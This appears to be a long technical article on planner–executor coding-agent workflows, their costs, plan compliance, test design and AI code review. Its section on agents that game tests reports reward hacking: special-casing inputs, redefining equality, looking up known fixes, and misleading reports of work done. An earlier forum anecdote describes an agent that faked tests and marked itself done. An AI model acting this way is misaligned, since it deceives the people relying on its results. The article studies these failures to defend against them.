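On average, people trusted the flawed plans about as often as the sound ones (86% and 87%). These averages make people's judgment look worse than it was, because the credit card plan usually worked despite its flaw, so trusting it was reasonable. The clearest failure was in the currency task. The assistant could perform only one action per step, but the plan put both exchanges into one step, so the assistant always missed one. Nearly nine in ten people trusted this plan, even though the researchers had explained the one-action limit in a tutorial.

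Letting people edit the plans didn't solve the problem. In the two groups that could edit them, only 10% and 13% ended up with both currency exchanges done correctly. Editing also damaged sound plans. The success rate for the alarm task fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan but not the later actions. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". People with more experience of automatic assistants were, if anything, slightly worse at judging whether the assistant's results were correct.

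Reviewing a plan can't catch mistakes the assistant makes later in carrying it out. For the trip to Japan, the plan was sound, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who couldn't edit the plan, approving each action raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, but most still let the wrong itinerary through. Across all six tasks, people who could intervene at both stages succeeded 56% of the time, against 54% for those who only watched, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Taking part in both stages was also more mentally demanding.

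It is hard to say how far this applies to programmers. The participants earned an extra five pence for each good plan or correct result, and GPT-3.5 was far weaker than today's planners. An engineer who knows the shop's code has more relevant knowledge than the participants did, and more at stake. But a coding plan refers to functions its reader may never have read, and the fault in `list_orders` is harder to see than two exchanges in one step. Better planners also make fewer mistakes, which may lead people to check less carefully.

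The plans in the experiment were well organized and covered most of what the tasks required, which He and colleagues think is why people trusted them. They suggest showing the predicted action next to each step so that people can see what their plan would lead to. For the export, the planner could run `list_orders` on a test account with a cancelled order and put the result next to step 1. A reader who knows the account has four orders would see only three listed.

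## Handing the approved plan to a second model

Once the shop has approved the export plan, the staged workflow usually hands it to an executor, often a cheaper model in a new session, although the planner has already read the files and could write the code itself. Suppose the shop has corrected step 2 so that only the account's owner can export, and has added a cancelled order to the test account in step 1. Nobody has opened `list_orders`, so nobody knows yet that it leaves out cancelled orders.

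### What the executor receives

The executor gets the approved plan, the specification and the project's instruction file, and it can read the code. It doesn't see the planning conversation, so rejected ideas don't distract it, but it also misses anything the manager said that isn't in those documents.

*Coding with Claude Code*, a programmer's blog post, describes a handover of this kind for adding one field to an insurance workflow. The first plan touched seven files. Two agents then searched the code and found that a function the planner meant to write already existed, so the programmer cut the plan to five files. A fresh agent then implemented the revised plan in one pass.

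A team can't rely on the instruction file to fill gaps in the plan. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) cites a study in which 62.3% of such files covered build and run commands, but only 14.5% covered security. The shop's executor will probably learn from the file how to run the tests, but the plan has to include the rule about who may download a company's records.

The executor also needs to know what it may not decide. The shop might send this with the plan:

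```markdown
Carry out plan.md. Read spec.md and the project instructions first.
Take one step at a time: make the change, run its check, commit.
Do not edit plan.md or spec.md, and do not weaken a check.
```

Stop and ask before you
- change a file that the plan does not list
- replace a function that the plan tells you to use
- add a library or change the database
- try a third time to make the same check pass

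At the end, list every departure from the plan, with the reason.
```

The executor can still choose variable names and how to arrange a loop, but not who may export, what the file contains or what counts as finished.

The executor soon needs these rules in step 1. The check requires a row for the cancelled order, but `list_orders` doesn't return one. The executor could change `list_orders`, but then cancelled orders would appear on the "My orders" page. It could also write a separate query for the export or delete the cancelled order from the test. Deleting the order is plainly wrong, and the choice between the other two options affects a page nobody meant to change. The executor should stop and ask, and the answer should go into the plan before work continues.

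Committing after each step makes the work easier to undo and to check, because a reader can compare each commit with one step of the plan. Executors can also work in parallel, each on its own branch (a separate line of changes that someone merges later). One could build the spreadsheet in `exports/build.py` while another adds the button to `account/page.html`. Steps 2 and 3 are less suited to parallel work, since both probably change `exports/routes.py`. Steps 1 to 3 also share `tests/test_export.py`, so parallel executors would make conflicting edits there unless the plan gave each its own test file.

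### What the split costs and saves

People give four reasons for handing the plan to a second model: lower cost, faster work, a clean context and a written record. Only cost and speed are reasons to switch models, because a new session with the planning model has an equally clean context and works from the same file. Users can also pay for more speed without switching, since Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 in a fast mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

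The size of the saving depends on how an agent uses tokens. At each step it sends the whole conversation again, so most of its input is text that the provider has already processed. Anthropic keeps that text in a cache and charges much less for rereading it. These are the list prices per million tokens from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Anthropic's *Pricing*, with Fable's storage price worked out from the usual rule of 1.25 times the input price:

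| | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing new text for five minutes | $10 | $5 | $2.50 |
| Rereading stored text | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Output | $40 | $20 | $10 |

Suppose that planning the export adds 90,000 tokens to the conversation, rereads 1 million and outputs 10,000. Execution takes 100 steps and outputs 50,000 tokens. If execution continues in the planner's session, the conversation grows from 90,000 to 190,000 tokens. It averages 140,000, so the model rereads 14 million tokens over the 100 steps. A new session starts by reading the plan and the relevant files, which takes 40,000 tokens. The conversation then grows to 140,000 tokens and averages 90,000, so the model rereads only 9 million.

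| Who does the work | Planning | Execution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable, one session | $1.50 | $5.80 | $7.30 |
| Fable plans, a new Fable session executes | $1.50 | $5.20 | $6.70 |
| Fable plans, Sonnet executes | $1.50 | $2.65 | $4.15 |
| Opus plans, a new Opus session executes | $0.85 | $3.50 | $4.35 |

Splitting the work between Fable and Sonnet saves $3.15, or 43%, compared with one long Fable session. But 60 cents of that saving comes from starting a new session, whichever model runs it. Opus can do both jobs for only 20 cents more than the pair.

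Sonnet's input and output prices are a quarter of Fable's, but its execution costs about half as much because rereading costs the same on both. Anthropic usually prices a reread at a tenth of the input price, which would be $0.80 for Fable. One long Fable session would then cost $16.30, compared with $4.75 for the split. Savings measured under the general rule are therefore unlikely to predict the savings with Fable 5.2 accurately. If the manager takes more than five minutes to review the plan, the cache expires, and storing the text again adds $0.90 to the cost of the single session.

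All of this assumes that Sonnet succeeds. A lecture at UT Austin describes a cheaper call that fails the quality check as "paid rework, and often a second call". If Sonnet's code is unusable and Fable has to redo the execution, the job costs $9.35. Counting only tokens, the split breaks even with two Fable sessions when Sonnet fails on nearly half of the jobs that Fable would have got right. If a person who earns $60 an hour also spends 20 minutes on each failed diff before rejecting it, the break-even point drops to about one job in ten. A cheap executor therefore makes most sense where automated tests catch its failures before anyone reads the code.

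### The case for one model in one session

Many programmers doubt that the split improves the code. Two of them, akhrail1996 and arialdomartini, argued this on the forum Hacker News. The first runs agents on Opus every day and finds that one conversation with good context already gives solid results. He suspects that dividing the work into "architect" and "developer" gives people a sense of control without catching more errors.

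The second had tried it with some colleagues. They gave a requirement to a group of agents with different roles, which discussed it at a cost of about $12. A single prompt in Claude Code produced a similarly good result for $0.30. He suggests that people divide jobs because nobody can master every field. A model doesn't have that limit, but coordinating several agents still costs money.

This was one trial of agents debating a requirement, which involves many more messages than passing a file to an executor. Another user replied that a job that can be done for 30 cents may be too easy to show a difference between the methods.

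The better replies concern permissions. In lbreakjai's setup, the worker can't edit the plan, and the planner and tester can't change the code. sigbottle describes an agent that did everything itself. It replaced what should have been network tests with a command that printed "completed", searched the output for that word, and then ticked the item off in the plan. Separate permissions would at least have kept the agent from marking its own work as done.

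The programmer whose workflow started the discussion, stavros, largely agrees with the critics. He doesn't think splitting work between agents on the same model helps much. He has Sonnet write the code to save tokens, and has other models review it to get a different perspective.

### Planner and executor pairs in tests

The coding tool Aider popularized the split in 2024. As never_inline recalls in the same discussion, its "architect" model described the changes and a weaker "editor" model formatted them as a diff. Results improved, but the strong model handed over only the formatting, so this is weak evidence about whether handing over a whole job works.

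Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, came closer to the question. They had one small open model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, attempt the 500 programming issues in SWE-bench Verified and changed only where its plan came from:

| Source of the plan | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| No plan | 42.8% |
| The executor itself | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% or 56.0%, depending on settings |
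| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

A good plan clearly helps a weak executor, but about a third of the best gain came from planning itself, with no second model. The planning stage also allowed up to 500 turns of exploring the code, so the plans included what that extra searching found. The researchers didn't run Sonnet 4.5 alone, so the results don't show how much using the cheap executor reduced performance.

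Opus was the more capable model but the worse planner here. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that its plans may have required more reasoning than a small executor could manage. The gap could also be chance, since the better Opus result was only nine issues behind. Still, it is sensible to write a plan for the model that will carry it out, with smaller steps for a weaker executor.

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, tried every pairing of four models on SWE-bench Lite. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with one model in both roles in bold:

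| Planner | GPT-5.4 executes | Opus 4.6 executes | MiniMax-M2.7 executes | GLM-5.1 executes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | **68.2** | 71.6 | 76.2 | 44.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7 | **66.4** | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 48.1 | 49.1 | **20.2** | 52.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 60.0 | 65.8 | 54.7 | **68.0** |

The best pair beat every model working with its own plans, and it cost about two cents a task. But only two of the twelve mixed pairs did better than their stronger member did when it both planned and executed. Some did far worse. For example, GPT-5.4 solved 68.2% of tasks with its own plans and 31.7% with Opus's. Part of that drop may be due to the test setup, but it is still a good reason to try a pair on one's own tasks before adopting it.

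The evidence is mixed on whether the planner should be the stronger model. *PEAR* (2025) found that a better executor couldn't make up for a weak planner. But in tests by Jiang and colleagues, GLM-5.1 solved 72.0% of tasks with plans from the small open model GPT-OSS-20B, more than it solved with its own plans. The executor is the better place to look for savings, since on these tasks it cost a median of 4.3 times as much as the planner.

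### A cheaper model that asks for advice

In the reverse design, the cheaper model runs the task from the start and consults a stronger "advisor" when it needs to. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the advisor reads the cheaper model's full transcript and returns a short plan or correction. The advisor has no tools, so it can't open a file to check a guess.

The design suits work where the difficult decision appears only partway through. The shop's planner couldn't foresee the problem with `list_orders`, but an executor with an advisor can call the advisor when the problem comes up. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* compares this design with Claude Code's `opusplan` setting, which uses Opus in plan mode and Sonnet for execution.

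In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as advisor scored 2.7 percentage points higher on SWE-bench Multilingual than Sonnet alone, and cost 11.9% less per task. The advisor may not account for all of the difference, because Sonnet's solo runs used extended thinking, while the runs with an advisor had thinking turned off and used a special prompt.

Anthropic has also compared such a pair with the advisor alone. On SWE-bench Pro, Sonnet 5 consulted Fable 5 about once per task and reached about 92% of Fable's performance for 63% of the cost, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which trained a policy for when to consult, recovered 44–81% of the performance gap between executor and advisor on three benchmarks, for less than half the cost of using the advisor throughout. Part of the remaining gap came from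 advice that the executor didn't follow.

When the executor consults the advisor also matters. Anthropic found that reminding Haiku 4.5 to consult early raised its pass rate by about 7 points. The same reminder made no difference to Sonnet overall, but was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points on work where the executor would normally have asked much later. The advisor has less to read when it is consulted early.

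In Claude Code, the advisor also rereads the whole conversation at full price each time. With Fable 5.2 and a 90,000-token conversation, one consultation would cost about 80 cents, so two would cost slightly more than the shop's entire plan.

Another drawback for human review is that the strong model's advice goes to the executor without a person having to approve it. When the newest Opus is the advisor, its advice arrives encrypted, so the executor can read it but the user can't. A team that wants human approval still needs a plan to review before the work starts.

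### Which jobs are worth splitting

The quality results mostly support the critics. Planning first helps, but one model can both plan and execute. Mixed pairs usually did worse than their stronger member, and in the clearest coding comparison with a strong model working alone (Fable 5 on SWE-bench Pro), the strong model did better. None of these studies compared a strong model doing the whole task in one session with a cheaper model executing that same strong model's plan, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

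One strong model is therefore the better default for a job that fits comfortably in a session, especially one that keeps requiring decisions, such as tracing an unfamiliar fault. A few dollars spent on tokens matter little compared with an afternoon of an engineer's time. If the bill is still too high, *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026) recommends first adjusting caching, instructions and effort settings, which many applications can do without losing performance.

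Handing the plan to a second model is worthwhile when the execution is long and mechanical and tests can check the result, such as the same edit in 400 files. It also helps when several executors work at once, or when the plan waits days for approval and nobody wants to resume the old session. The shop's export is a borderline case. Splitting it between Fable and Sonnet would save a couple of dollars, but one misread permission rule would cost far more.

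A workflow with only one model can still have an approval gate, since the planner can wait for a "yes" and then carry out the plan itself. With one model or two, approval gives people real control only if the executor follows the plan.

### How closely agents follow a plan

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a research coding agent, with four models. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The researchers labelled each action with its phase and calculated three scores between 0 and 1:

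- **Phase compliance** is the share of planned phases that appear at all.
- **Order compliance** is the length of the longest run of phases in the right order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- **Fidelity** is the number of planned phases divided by the number of distinct phases, planned or not, so unplanned ones lower it.

Overall compliance is the cube root of the product of the three scores. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has covered two of the four phases, in the right order. It scores 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which gives 0.63 overall.

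The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small followed the planned phases in order but added others. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug, mainly on easier problems. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing to the plan but skipped phases or did them in the wrong order. Average compliance was 13% lower on the harder SWE-bench Pro.

Following the plan generally correlated with success, though the link was statistically significant for only two of the four models. Removing the plan lowered the success rate of all four. A plan missing an important phase could be worse than no plan, so an approved plan with such a gap can do harm. Repeating the plan every five steps improved success across the models, and teams can easily do the same.

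Following the plan could also make results worse. In some runs, a model wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug, as instructed, and then tried repeatedly to pass it without making progress. Without a plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug. A rule to stop after repeated failures would let a person correct the test.

These results come from fairly weak models and a general procedure, whereas the shop's plan names specific files, functions and permissions. An agent could follow all four phases perfectly and still let the wrong employee download the records.

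### Comparing the diff with the plan

The quickest way to find departures is to compare the files that changed with the files in the plan. Suppose the shop's executor didn't stop to ask about the cancelled orders. The command `git diff --stat main...HEAD` lists the changed files and the number of lines in each:

```text
account/page.html     |  6 +
exports/build.py      | 64 +
exports/routes.py     | 41 +
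orders/queries.py     |  5 +-
tests/test_export.py  | 88 +
```

The plan doesn't mention `orders/queries.py`, where the executor changed `list_orders` to make the check in step 1 pass. The export is now correct, but customers will see cancelled orders on the "My orders" page. A reader who started with the 88 lines of tests might never have reached this change. Comparing the two lists takes less than a minute.

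The reviewer should also trace each step of the plan to the lines of the diff that carry it out. The executor may have skipped a step that has no matching lines. The reviewer should trace the plan's checks in the same way, because the executor may have kept a test but removed the cancelled order from its data without reporting it.

Matching file names won't reveal a wrong rule in the right file. If `exports/routes.py` lets any account administrator export, not just the owner, the file names still match, so someone has to read the condition or test it with an employee who isn't the owner. The diff also doesn't show skipped work, such as a check the executor never ran. For that, the shop needs the record of commands or, better, a fresh run of the tests.

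The executor's own list of departures from the plan is useful, but it will omit any the executor didn't notice. Some departures are improvements. If the shop decides that customers should see their cancelled orders after all, it can keep the change to `list_orders`, correct the plan and approve it again. Otherwise, the executor should restore the function and write a separate query for the export.

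## Tests and other automated checks

Comparing the diff with the plan shows whether the executor changed the right files. Finding out whether the code works requires running it, which automated checks can do for every change before a person reads it. But a check can only compare the code with a written expectation, and in an agent workflow the same model has often written both.

### The checks in order of cost

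It makes sense to run the fastest checks first, so that nobody waits ten minutes for a test to fail because of a misspelled name. The times below are rough and depend on the size of the program.

| Check | Time | Would catch in the export | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler or type checker | Seconds | Code that passes a customer's name where a function needs an account | Any employee can export |
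| Style rules | Seconds | An import that the team has banned | A link that works for 24 days instead of 24 hours |
| Unit tests | Seconds | A missing status column | Orders that `list_orders` leaves out |
| Integration tests | Minutes | Those missing orders, if the test data includes a cancelled one | Combinations nobody thought of |
| Security scan | Minutes | A password in the code, or a library with a known vulnerability | Any employee can export |
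| Property-based tests | Minutes | Faults that appear only with unusual combinations of orders | Rules that nobody wrote as a property |
| Mutation testing | Minutes to hours | Tests that still pass when the owner rule is missing | Tests with a wrong expected value |
| An agent using the program | Minutes, plus tokens | A download button that doesn't respond | Cases the agent doesn't try |

A security scanner looks for known kinds of vulnerability. It misses the shop's most serious risk because the rule that only the owner may export appears only in the specification.

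Software Mansion's *Going 10x* recommends telling agents to write dedicated linters, which are programs that search code for banned patterns. The shop could have one that rejects any file in `exports/` that imports the fraud module. The linter would enforce this rule every time, whereas an agent might not always follow a line in the instruction file.

Unit tests call one small piece of code, and integration tests run several pieces together. A unit test of the spreadsheet code might replace `list_orders` with a stand-in that returns four invented orders, and the code would produce four rows. An integration test that stores four orders, one of them cancelled, in a test database and calls the real `list_orders` would get three rows.

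A *property-based test* checks whether a rule holds for hundreds of inputs generated by a tool. For the export, the rule could be that the file has one row for every order in the database. If the tool generates orders of every status, it will soon produce a cancelled one, and the test will reveal the fault in `list_orders` even if nobody thought of cancelled orders.

*Mutation testing* checks the tests themselves. A tool makes many copies of the program, puts one small fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. In the shop's shipping rule, it might change `total >= 50` back to `total > 50`. If every test still passes, no test checks an order of exactly 50 euros. The usual score is the share of altered copies that fail a test, leaving out copies that behave like the original. If 2 of 40 copies behave like the original and 32 fail a test, the score is 32 / (40 − 2), or 84%. If the tests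 take 30 seconds per copy, the whole run takes 20 minutes, so a team may prefer to alter only the lines in the diff.

An agent can also open a browser and use the program as a customer would. The shop's agent should log in as an employee who doesn't own the account and try to download the file. When the agent finds a fault, the team should add an ordinary test for that fault, because it may not try the same thing next time.

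### Returning failures to the executor

When a check fails, its output goes back into the executor's context. The executor repairs the code and runs the check again, so a person sees the diff only once the checks pass or the executor gives up. The wording of the failure matters:

```text
FAILED tests/test_export.py::test_one_row_per_order
  Account 17 has 4 orders (1 cancelled). The file has 3 rows.
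```

A message that gave only "expected 4, got 3" would leave the executor to guess the cause.

The executor can run the type checker and linter after every edit, the unit tests after each step, and the slow checks at the end. CI should then run everything again on a clean machine, because the executor may have skipped a check or relied on a file that isn't in the diff. Repeated attempts to pass a failing check also need a limit, such as the shop's rule that the executor must ask before a third attempt.

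### A wrong test for wrong code

The specification for the export says that it includes refunded orders, with a label, so that the totals match the customer's bank statements. Suppose the executor takes this to mean that refunded orders count towards the total, and writes:

```python
def total_paid(orders):
    return sum(order.amount for order in orders)

def test_total_includes_refunded_orders():
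    orders = [Order(80, "paid"), Order(40, "refunded")]
    assert total_paid(orders) == 120
```

The customer paid 80 euros and 40 euros and got the 40 back, so the bank statement comes to 80. But the function returns 120 and the test requires 120, so every check passes. Coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, is 100% for this function. The test's name resembles the specification, so a hurried reviewer may think the executor got this right.

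The test would score highly in mutation testing, because almost any change to the function changes the result. But the test would also fail if the function were corrected to leave out refunded orders, because the code and the test come from the same misreading.

### Who should write the tests

Several remedies are common, but only some of them would help with this fault:

| Remedy | Would it catch the wrong total? | Main weakness |
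|---|---|---|
| Write the tests from the specification before the code | Yes, if the writer works out that the answer is 80 | The same model may misread the specification at this point too |
| Have a separate model write the tests | Probably, if it sees the specification but not the code | Two models can share a misreading |
| Stop the executor from editing the tests | No, if the test is already wrong | It protects wrong tests as well as right ones |
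| Break the code deliberately and see whether the tests fail | No | It finds weak tests rather than wrong ones |

Writing the tests first gives the reviewer something short to check before any code exists. The team can also run the tests right away to make sure they fail, since a test that passes before the feature exists isn't testing the feature.

A separate model is useful for writing tests mainly because it may interpret the sentence about refunds differently from the model that wrote the code. The test then fails, and the shop discovers that the sentence has two readings. The test-writing model shouldn't be given the code, because it might copy the code's answer into the test.

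The easiest remedy is for a person to put one worked example in the specification, such as "Orders of 80 and 40 euros, the second refunded, give a total of 80." This takes a minute and gives the executor and whoever writes the tests the same answer to work from. The shop should do this for the total and for who may export, and can leave most other tests to a model. Teams that rewrite an existing program have an easier time, because its old tests already contain many of the right answers.

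### Agents that game the tests

Besides making mistakes, agents sometimes get a failing test to pass in ways their instructions forbid, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this by altering tests so that they contradicted the written task. An agent that follows the task must fail such a test, so any pass counts as reward hacking. In one example, the test requires a function to report that 7 is not prime. An agent can pass it by adding `if x == 7: return False` to otherwise correct code.

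GPT-5 gamed the tests in 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote special cases for the tested inputs. A few methods were more elaborate, such as redefining `==` so that every comparison returned true.

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, ran a similar experiment on newer models. They wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification, and ran every model 120 times:

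| Model | Gamed the test | Clearly explained the conflict when it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% | 29% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% | 36% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 84% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 0% |

These rates depend heavily on the instructions. The agents were told to follow the specification, but also that the task would count as accepted when all tests passed. Ozer and Nti then added a short instruction that the specification takes priority, and that the agent should leave any test that contradicts it failing and report the conflict. None of the seven models gamed a test in the 280 runs with this instruction. Any team can easily add it to its executor's instructions.

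Locking the test files would have helped much less, because in 440 of the 467 runs with gaming, the agent didn't edit the tests and instead changed its own code to fit the bad test. The agents' reports were often misleading too. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about preserving a "calibration expectation" after making a temperature converter return a wrong value at 100°C.

Hiding the tests works better against gaming. Zhong and colleagues found that it reduced gaming to nearly zero, but agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. A reasonable compromise is to let the executor use most of the tests and hold back a few for the end. *SpecBench* (2026) uses this split to measure gaming on programs of 1,500 to 110,000 lines. The hidden tests have to check the behaviour in the specification, not one programmer's implementation of it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1,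 the model failed some hidden tests with code that was equally valid or more rigorous.

The repair loop can encourage gaming. When Zhong and colleagues let agents resubmit after a failure, the average success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but the gaming rate on contradictory tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Giving agents the option to stop and flag the task for a person cut GPT-5's gaming rate from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1's. This is a good argument for the shop's rule about stopping to ask.

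Gaming can also spread between agents that share their work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record contained a gamed solution marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it also gamed the test. Claude Opus 5.5 was again an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted gamed solution. Rejecting gamed solutions helped only partly. A reviewer agent rejected 171 of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw one in the record still gamed the test. Teams with several executors should therefore remove rejected solutions from the shared branch and repair the faulty test before the next agent starts.

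The two results for Opus 5.5 are encouraging, but they come from small programming problems. *EvilGenie* (2025) found less gaming in newer Anthropic reasoning models, but couldn't rule out that they had shifted to gaming harder tasks instead. Earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 still gamed 45% of one set of impossible coding problems, according to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of an Anthropic system card.

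Agents can also try to pass tests by searching for the answers. Anthropic flagged attempts to get answers or hidden tests from outside the task in roughly 20% to 28% of episodes in training environments that Claude Mythos 5.1 (the same model as Fable 5.1, with fewer safeguards) shared with other recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 earned a reward from such attempts in only about 0.06% of episodes in a large set of coding environments.

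METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same setup. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

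### Would maintainers merge code that passes?

Code can pass legitimate tests and still be unfit to merge. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measured how often this happens. Four active maintainers of three open-source projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches by five AI models. Nearly all of these patches had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and were not told which patches were written by humans and which by AI.

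The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions varied considerably even on work that had already been good enough. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so a model with a merge rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have refused roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below their automated test scores.

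The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing a patch:

- **Code quality:** the code was too long or ignored the project's conventions.
- **Damage elsewhere:** the patch fixed the issue but broke other code.
- **Core functionality:** the patch didn't properly fix the issue, although it passed the tests.

Better tests could catch many of the faults in the last two groups. A reader has to find most problems with code quality, although a linter can enforce some conventions.

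The study put the models at a disadvantage by giving them one attempt and no chance to respond to comments, which a human contributor would normally get. It also favored them, because METR told the maintainers to ignore whether a patch included proper tests. The maintainers had no CI, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the refusal rate is weak evidence about today's models. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

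### Newer models and stricter benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its value since those models came out. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) recounts how OpenAI argued in February 2026 that the benchmark no longer measured the best models, because of faulty tests and solutions that had leaked into training data. Harder benchmarks built from public projects have a related problem. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the known fix in 63% of its successful solutions on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor blocked access to the project history and most of the internet, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

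*FrontierCode*, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, is closer to METR's question. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers wrote the tasks, spent over 40 hours on each one, and defined what they would merge. AI Beat (2026) notes that their criteria include whether the agent's own tests are correct. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that a submission scores zero if it fails any essential criterion.

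Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50.9% on the main set of FrontierCode tasks and 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro. The gap suggests that meeting a maintainer's full standard is still much harder than passing the tests. Because the two benchmarks use different tasks, the gap doesn't measure the share of passing patches that a maintainer would reject.

Fable 5.1 did best on FrontierCode at medium effort. At higher settings it solved more tasks, but it also made more small changes that nobody had requested, such as adding a comment in a neighbouring file or an extra CI job. FrontierCode counts any change outside the task's scope as a failure, even a helpful one. Anthropic found that telling the model to be brief reduced these edits. In the shop, comparing the changed files with the plan would reveal most of the rest.

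## Review by other models

A reviewer agent can look for faults that no test describes, and it usually reports them as comments on particular lines of the pull request. It also starts quickly. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) found median waits of 1.2 to 4.7 minutes for a first AI review on public GitHub projects where agents wrote the code. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the median wait for a first review on the company's own projects was often measured in hours.

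### What the reviewer agent can see

The faults an agent can find depend on what is in its context. Suppose the shop's export crashes for customers with no orders, lets any administrator download the file, and relies on the executor's change to `list_orders`.

| Given to the agent | Fault it can now find |
|---|---|
| The diff | The export crashes when a customer has no orders |
| The specification | Any administrator can export, but only the owner should |
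| The plan | `orders/queries.py` has changed, but no step mentions it |
| The rest of the code | The "My orders" page also calls `list_orders`, so customers will see cancelled orders there |

OpenAI and Anthropic both let their AI reviewers explore code beyond the diff. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's reviewer, Trębacz (2025) reported that giving the reviewer access to the whole repository worked much better than giving it only the diff.

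Documents can also mislead a reviewer. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty condition in the browser-testing tool Selenium that every model tested approved. A code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do, and the models relied on both. It therefore makes sense to tell the agent to treat the description as a claim to check. The agent still needs the specification to check who may export.

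### From a suspicion to a ranked comment

Yang and colleagues found that reviewer agents spent about three quarters of their turns reading and searching code, and only 8% running it. The agents opened the file with the bug in 96% of runs and raised some problem in that file in 80%, but identified the actual bug in only 56%. So when they missed a bug, they had usually opened the right file but failed to recognize the fault.

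Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a more elaborate design, in which several agents examine each pull request. Some look for faults in the changed lines, and others check that different files are still consistent with each other. A verifier then tests each finding. For example, one agent might report that the export's download link works without a login. The verifier would try the link, reach the login page and discard the finding. A last agent removes duplicates and ranks the remaining findings by severity.

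A review takes about 20 minutes on average, according to InfoQ (2026), and costs $15–25, according to daily.dev. At Anthropic, the share of pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company adopted the system. The system found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of changes of under 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, but that figure excludes wrong comments that they ignored without objecting.

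ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's account, explains that OpenAI also put precision (the share of findings that are real) before recall (the share of real faults that the agent finds), because developers who get too many false alarms stop reading the comments. Inside OpenAI, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the comments.

Discarding weak findings can also discard real bugs. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol to report more findings and then rank them, it found 62.7% of known bugs, up from 57.3%, at a slightly lower cost. Claude Opus 5 gained almost nothing from the same instruction because it already reported about six findings per review. Agents generally ranked their findings well, with 89% of the correct ones among an agent's first three. A team can therefore ask for a long list and read the top of it closely.

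### How many bugs one reviewer finds

The benchmark behind these figures, CRBugBench, contains 1,000 bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers caught half of them before the merge, while the rest were merged and later reported and fixed. The agent gets the code as it stood at the time, with no indication that it contains a bug, and succeeds if the bug is among its first five findings.

| Reviewer | Bugs that people caught | Bugs that escaped people | Cost per review |
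|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |

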